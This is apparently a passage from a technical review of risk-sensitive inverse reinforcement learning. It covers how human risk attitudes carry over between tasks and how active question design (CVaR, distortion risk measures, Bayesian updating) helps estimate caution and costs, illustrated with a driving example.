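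Knowing the costs makes an advantage for the risk-sensitive model easier to interpret, because the costs can't be adjusted to make the risk-neutral model fit cautious choices. It doesn't guarantee an advantage, as the yellow-light study shows. None of the laboratory studies tests whether a method can recover unknown costs and risk attitude together, as Singh and colleagues attempted in their driving simulator.

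Risk-sensitive models did better both with and without stated probabilities. The yellow-light study compares these conditions most directly. Some questions gave no probability, some described how often the light had turned red for earlier cars, and some stated the probability outright. Most people stopped in all three cases, even when they knew the light would turn red only 5 percent of the time. This suggests that misjudging the odds wasn't the only reason for their caution. However, the questions always went from least information to most, so people may have repeated their earlier answers.

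Pessimism and risk aversion can also be hard to separate in other species when the probabilities are unknown. *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes* fitted nested CVaR to the behaviour of mice exploring a possible danger. Either risk aversion or a pessimistic belief about the danger could explain the mice's behaviour.

These studies can't show whether the advantage grows with the size of the worst outcome. The laboratory participants risked points, small sums or imaginary fines. Coaches risked losing a professional match, but Sandholtz and colleagues didn't test whether their model predicted new decisions better than a risk-neutral one. The studies also used different measures of fit, so a larger number in one doesn't mean a larger advantage. Six tasks that differ in so many ways are also too few to isolate the effect of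 either of the other two conditions.

### Whether an attitude to risk carries over between tasks

People's estimated attitudes seem to carry over best between very similar tasks. Kwon and colleagues' parameters from one maze helped predict routes through another. In the ball-steering experiment, Nagengast and colleagues estimated each person's risk parameter separately under two different penalties for pushing, and the estimates were consistent for five of the six participants. This consistency is encouraging but weak evidence, because imprecise estimates can agree even when the true values differ. Nagengast and colleagues warn that the same people might show a different attitude in another task, because earlier studies found that risk sensitivity depends heavily on context.

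*The Experience-Experience Gap* reports that people's risky choices differed between two ways of learning about the same kind of gamble. In one task, participants watched the outcomes from different treasure chests before choosing between them. They preferred less variable chests more often when the outcomes were mainly gains than when they were mainly losses, as prospect theory predicts. In the other, a bandit task, participants learned about the chests by choosing repeatedly, and their pattern of risky choices was qualitatively different. Participants in both tasks usually chose the chest with the higher average, so the difference wasn't simply a failure to learn.

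Football coaches seem to become more risk-tolerant in the opponent's half, but part of this change may come from the estimation method. A program that maximises the chance of winning everywhere on the field also had a higher estimated $\tau$ in the opponent's half. Sandholtz and colleagues suggest that biased success rates may contribute. Without the program for comparison, an analyst could have attributed the whole change to the coaches' preferences.

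An average change between tasks doesn't rule out stable differences between people. If everyone drives more cautiously on a wet road, the most cautious driver on a dry road may still be the most cautious on a wet one. Estimates from one road would then rank drivers correctly on the other, but they would predict the wrong following distances unless the analyst adjusted for the weather.

The level of caution matters if an analyst estimates it from bets and then uses it to infer the costs of driving. Suppose the driver in the running example gives braking a weight of 0.219 on the road, but the same person's bets imply a weight of only 0.15. The driver's choices on the road imply an assessed cost of about 4.4 for staying close. Using the weight from the bets, the analyst would infer a crash cost of $4.4/0.15$, or about 29, when the true cost is 20.

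## Choosing questions that reveal an attitude to risk

An analyst who estimates caution and costs in the same task doesn't need to carry over an estimate of caution from another task. But ordinary recordings may never contain the choices that distinguish caution from a high crash cost or a mistaken belief, such as choices in which an impact is certain. Some researchers have therefore developed methods in which the learner, the algorithm that estimates the person's attitude to risk, chooses the situations the person faces.

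### Letting the learner drive the car ahead

Chen and colleagues developed a version of RS-IRL in which the learner controls the disturbance. In a car-following task, the learner drives the car ahead and chooses whether to brake, accelerate or keep its speed. The person's response then cuts the simplex again, as in the linear-programming method of Majumdar and colleagues.

To avoid redundant cuts, which can leave the estimated envelope too large, the learner scores each manoeuvre by how much the resulting cuts would differ in direction from earlier successful ones. It simulates the situation that would follow the manoeuvre and many random responses by the person, then calculates the direction of each resulting cut. This does not require solving the linear program, because a cut's direction depends only on the person's costs under each disturbance. The learner then picks a manoeuvre with probability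 proportional to the exponential of its score.

The driver's choice of a gap of 2 when braking was the worse event fixed the upper end of the envelope at 0.2 but revealed nothing about the lower end. Suppose one manoeuvre would lead to more situations of that kind, and a second would lead to situations where driving on is worse. The first scores −1 because it would lead to cuts in the same direction as the earlier one, and the second scores 1 because its cuts would be in the opposite direction. The learner therefore picks the second manoeuvre with probability $e/(e + e^{-1})$, or 0.88. The driver's choice in the new situations can reveal the lower end.

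Chen and colleagues compared the two versions on six simulated systems, with 30 runs of 100 choices each. The active version's predictions improved faster and varied less between runs. The original version also converged quickly in many runs, but was slow when many of the randomly generated situations were redundant. Chen and colleagues report error curves but not how many choices the active version saved.

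They also collected data from people in a driving simulator, but there the car ahead chose its manoeuvres with fixed probabilities. They checked afterwards which manoeuvres the active version would have chosen. At one participant's most informative stage, it would have made the car accelerate with probability 0.42 and keep its speed with probability 0.38, only a slight preference. The study therefore doesn't show how much active learning would help when learning from people.

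On a real road, the learner might have to brake sharply in front of someone to find out how they respond. A driver who sees more braking than usual may also come to expect it, so the learner's choices could change the envelope it is trying to measure.

### Attitudes as functions of probability

Hypothetical questions avoid both problems. The learner presents each option's possible costs and their probabilities, and the person chooses. If the person believes the stated probabilities, a mistaken belief can no longer explain the choice.

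A convenient way to describe attitudes to stated probabilities is a distortion function $h$, which turns a probability into a weight, with $h(0) = 0$ and $h(1) = 1$. For a cost $Z$ with possible values $0 = z_0 < z_1 < \dots < z_n$, the distortion risk measure is

$$\rho_h(Z) = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (z_k - z_{k-1})\, h\big(P(Z \ge z_k)\big).$$

Each increase in cost is multiplied by $h(t)$, where $t$ is the probability of reaching it. In the running example, staying close costs 20 with probability 0.1, so its assessed cost is $20\,h(0.1)$. If $h(t) = t$, this is the expected cost of 2. CVaR has $h(t) = \min(t/\alpha, 1)$, which gives 4 at $\alpha = 0.5$. For value-at-risk, $h$ jumps from 0 to 1 at $\alpha$.

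The measure is coherent if $h$ is increasing and concave, meaning that it rises less and less steeply. Unlike an envelope, $h$ can't distinguish braking from lane changes, because it depends only on probabilities.

### Designing a question that separates two candidates

In *Eliciting Risk Aversion with Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Interactive Questioning*, Cheng, Coache and Jaimungal (2023) let the learner set the probabilities. The learner starts with a finite list of candidates, each consisting of a cost function and a coherent distortion risk measure, and assumes that one is correct. Cheng and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, any two different candidates imply different best options in at least one question.

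Suppose that the costs are known and a driver uses CVaR at either $\alpha = 0.2$ or $\alpha = 0.5$. The learner offers the driver a choice between a 50 percent chance of a cost of 10 and a 15 percent chance of a cost of 20.

| Candidate | 50% chance of 10 | 15% chance of 20 | Preferred option |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha = 0.2$ | 10 | 15 | 50% chance of 10 |
| $\alpha = 0.5$ | 10 | 6 | 15% chance of 20 |

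The probabilities have to be large enough, because if both were below 0.2, each candidate's CVaR would be proportional to its expected cost, and the two measures would always rank the candidates the same way.

Cheng and colleagues' proof requires at least three possible outcomes with different costs. With only two, everyone prefers the option with the lower chance of the higher cost, as with Ellsberg's urns. The proof also requires a limit on the weight a candidate gives to the very worst cases, so $h$ can't be infinitely steep at zero.

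For at least some pairs of people, this limit arises because each option in the proof's questions has only one possible loss. Suppose a medium loss is half as bad as a large one for a risk-neutral person, and 0.7 times as bad for a cautious person with $h(t) = t^{0.515}$. Both find any chance of the medium loss about as bad as half that chance of the large one, so they answer all these questions the same way. A question can separate them if one of its options has two possible losses. If one option has a 25 percent chance of the large loss and a 50 percent chance of the medium one, and the other has only a 54 percent chance of the large loss, the risk-neutral person chooses the first and the cautious person chooses the second.

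For each candidate, the learner calculates the regret, which is how much worse the person's choice is than the best option according to that candidate. It then gives each candidate a weight proportional to $e^{-k \times \text{total regret}}$, where $k$ sets how quickly it learns. If the driver chooses the 50 percent chance of 10, the regret is 0 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 4 for $\alpha = 0.5$. With costs rescaled so that 20 becomes 1, and with $k = 4$, equal starting weights become 0.69 and 0.31.

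A good question is one where the two candidates imply strong and opposite preferences. The learner therefore calculates the regret under each candidate of choosing the option that is best under the other, and multiplies the two regrets. In the example, the product is $5 \times 4 = 20$. Raising the probability of the cost of 20 from 0.15 to 0.175 increases the product to $7.5 \times 3 = 22.5$, the largest possible with the other option unchanged. The learner can maximise this product for the two leading candidates, or its average over many pairs.

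In a simulation with 36 candidates, random questions took up to 5,000 rounds to identify the right one, and designed questions were much faster. Cheng and colleagues also tested a case where the true attitude was missing from the list. The learner settled on a nearby candidate with designed questions but stayed undecided with random ones. Cheng and colleagues count this in favour of designed questions, but the true risk parameter, 0.24, was halfway between two candidates, 0.22 and 0.26, so indecision was arguably the more accurate result.

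### Questions about longer plans

In the multi-period version, the learner sets the probabilities of moving between states, and the person gives a plan with an action for every state. Cheng and colleagues assume that the person uses a nested risk measure and multiplies costs that occur one stage later by a discount factor $r$, which the learner must also identify.

Suppose a traffic jam costs 10 per stage, and the driver gives a weight of 0.8 to still being in it at the next stage. The driver can instead leave for good after one further stage, which costs 20. The assessed cost is $10/(1 - 0.8r)$ for waiting and $10 + 20r$ for leaving. With $r = 0.5$, these are 16.7 and 20, so the driver waits. With $r = 0.9$, they are 35.7 and 28, so the driver leaves. The learner can use this choice to distinguish two equally cautious drivers who differ in patience.

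Cheng and colleagues prove that a suitable set of transition probabilities exists for any two candidates, under the same conditions as before. In simulations, again with 36 candidates, learning was slower than in the one-period version because the learner also had to find the discount factor.

### Updating on answers that may be wrong

The simulated people in Cheng and colleagues' tests always chose the best option, but *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Liu and Wei, 2026) allows for mistakes. It assumes only that the person's chance of choosing the preferred option is always above some level greater than one half. Its distortion functions don't have to be concave or even increasing, so the candidates include value-at-risk and the range between the best and worst outcomes. The costs are known sums of money, so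 the method doesn't have to separate caution from an unknown cost function.

Liu and colleagues prove that for any two candidates, some question can tell them apart unless one distortion function is a multiple of the other. In that case, both candidates always rank the options the same way. A distortion risk measure is a weighted sum of an option's costs, sorted from lowest to highest. When two sets of weights aren't proportional, some change to the sorted costs lowers one sum and raises the other. For example, adding 2 to the costs in the better half of cases and subtracting 1 in the worse half raises the expected cost by 0.5 but lowers CVaR at $\alpha = 0.5$ by 1. The learner can apply this change to an option whose costs rise steeply enough to stay in the same order, then ask the person to choose between the original and the changed version.

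After each answer, the learner updates the probability of every candidate by Bayes' rule. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\alpha = 0.5$ are equally likely for the driver, who chooses the preferred option 80 percent of the time. The learner asks the question in the table, and the driver takes the 50 percent chance of 10. Someone with $\alpha = 0.2$ would do so with probability 0.8, and someone with $\alpha = 0.5$ with probability 0.2. Multiplying by the prior probabilities gives

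$$0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4 \quad \text{and} \quad 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.1.$$

Dividing both by their sum gives 0.8 for $\alpha = 0.2$ and 0.2 for $\alpha = 0.5$. If the next answer also favours $\alpha = 0.2$, the probability of $\alpha = 0.2$ rises to 0.94. If it favours $\alpha = 0.5$, both probabilities return to 0.5. Later answers can therefore correct the effect of a lapse, unlike in the linear-programming method.

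The update ignores how much better one option is than the other under a candidate. Choosing a slightly worse option counts as much against the candidate as choosing a much worse one. This makes the method less dependent on a particular model of mistakes, but it discards information that the Boltzmann model would use.

### How many questions the learner needs

Liu and colleagues tested the method with 19 candidates on simulated investors choosing between stocks. The learner usually asked the question that best separated the two leading candidates, but one time in a hundred it chose a pair of candidates at random. When the simulated investor made the preferred choice only 60 percent of the time, the learner tentatively identified the right candidate after about 100 questions.

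A simple calculation with two candidates gives a similar number. The experiments cautiously assumed that choices match preferences 55 percent of the time, so a candidate needed a lead of 15 answers over the other to reach 95 percent probability. If the person's choices actually match their preferences 60 percent of the time, the correct candidate's lead grows by an average of 0.2 answers per question, and reaching 15 takes about 75 questions. Even after 100 questions on which the two candidates predict different answers, the wrong one would be level or ahead about 3 percent of the time.

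Liu and colleagues also prove that the learner's remaining doubt about the true candidate eventually shrinks exponentially. With high probability, after $m$ questions it is at most

$$(L-1)\, \exp\left(-cm + O\left(\sqrt{m \log m}\right)\right), \qquad c = (2\bar P - 1)\,\kappa\, \frac{2\varepsilon}{L(L-1)}.$$

Here $L$ is the number of candidates, $\bar P$ is the lowest probability of a correct choice, $\kappa$ sets how much weight the learner gives each answer, and $\varepsilon$ is the share of questions for which it picks the pair at random. They contrast this with Cheng and colleagues' method, whose error they describe as shrinking roughly with the inverse square root of the number of questions. At that rate, halving the error takes about four times as many questions. The 2023 paper itself proves that random questions eventually identify the right candidate, but it gives no rate.

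The exponential bound is far too loose for planning a questionnaire. It relies only on the randomly chosen pairs, which rarely include the two candidates that matter. With the settings of the 60 percent test and a 5 percent chance of error, it gives no guarantee until the person has answered more than three trillion questions. The evidence that about 100 questions can be enough comes from the simulations.

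The guarantee also requires the true attitude to be on the list. In one test, the simulated investor used CVaR at $\alpha = 0.05$, but the lowest level on the list was 0.1. The learner's probability concentrated on 0.1, which Liu and colleagues consider close. The difference is large for rare disasters, because a 1 percent chance of a cost of 20 has an assessed cost of 4 at $\alpha = 0.05$ and only 2 at $\alpha = 0.1$.

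### Asking people

These questions may be much harder for people than for simulated agents. One of Liu and colleagues' sample questions lists 11 possible losses for each of two portfolios. If we interpolate between the listed values, portfolio B has the lower average loss, A does better in the worst half of cases, and B does better in the worst tenth. So as the investor becomes more cautious, the right answer changes from B to A and back to B, which is hard to see in a list of 22 numbers.

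Mistakes on complex questions can distort the estimates. Belzil and Jagelka (2025), in *Separating Preferences from Endogenous Effort and Cognitive Noise in Observed Decisions*, estimate that ignoring inattention in a complex but commonly used task biases the median person's estimated risk aversion by 50 percent. They also found that people's mistakes depend on how burdensome the effort is and how much they gain from it, so a single error rate may not suit every question.

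Some errors don't average out over many questions. A randomised trial in *FinTech Brings a Bias from Psychology Labs to a Two-trillion-dollar Market* found that the order of the answers affected how automated investment advisers assessed their clients' attitude to risk, and how the clients then invested. If people tend to pick the first option, they may choose the wrong one more than half the time when their preference is weak, which violates Liu and colleagues' assumption. Randomising the order would turn much of this bias into ordinary noise.

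Even an accurate measurement may not predict behaviour outside the questionnaire. Schneider and Sutter (2026), in *Risk Preferences and Field Behavior*, cite many studies that link measured risk aversion to outcomes such as health and financial success, but also many in which measured risk aversion failed to predict behaviour in the field. Stating the probabilities in a question prevents mistaken beliefs about them, but also removes the ambiguity drivers face on the road. Someone who accepts a stated 10 percent chance of a crash may still hang back when the chance is unknown. Respondents also answer in safety and with time to think, and may choose differently when the car ahead brakes.
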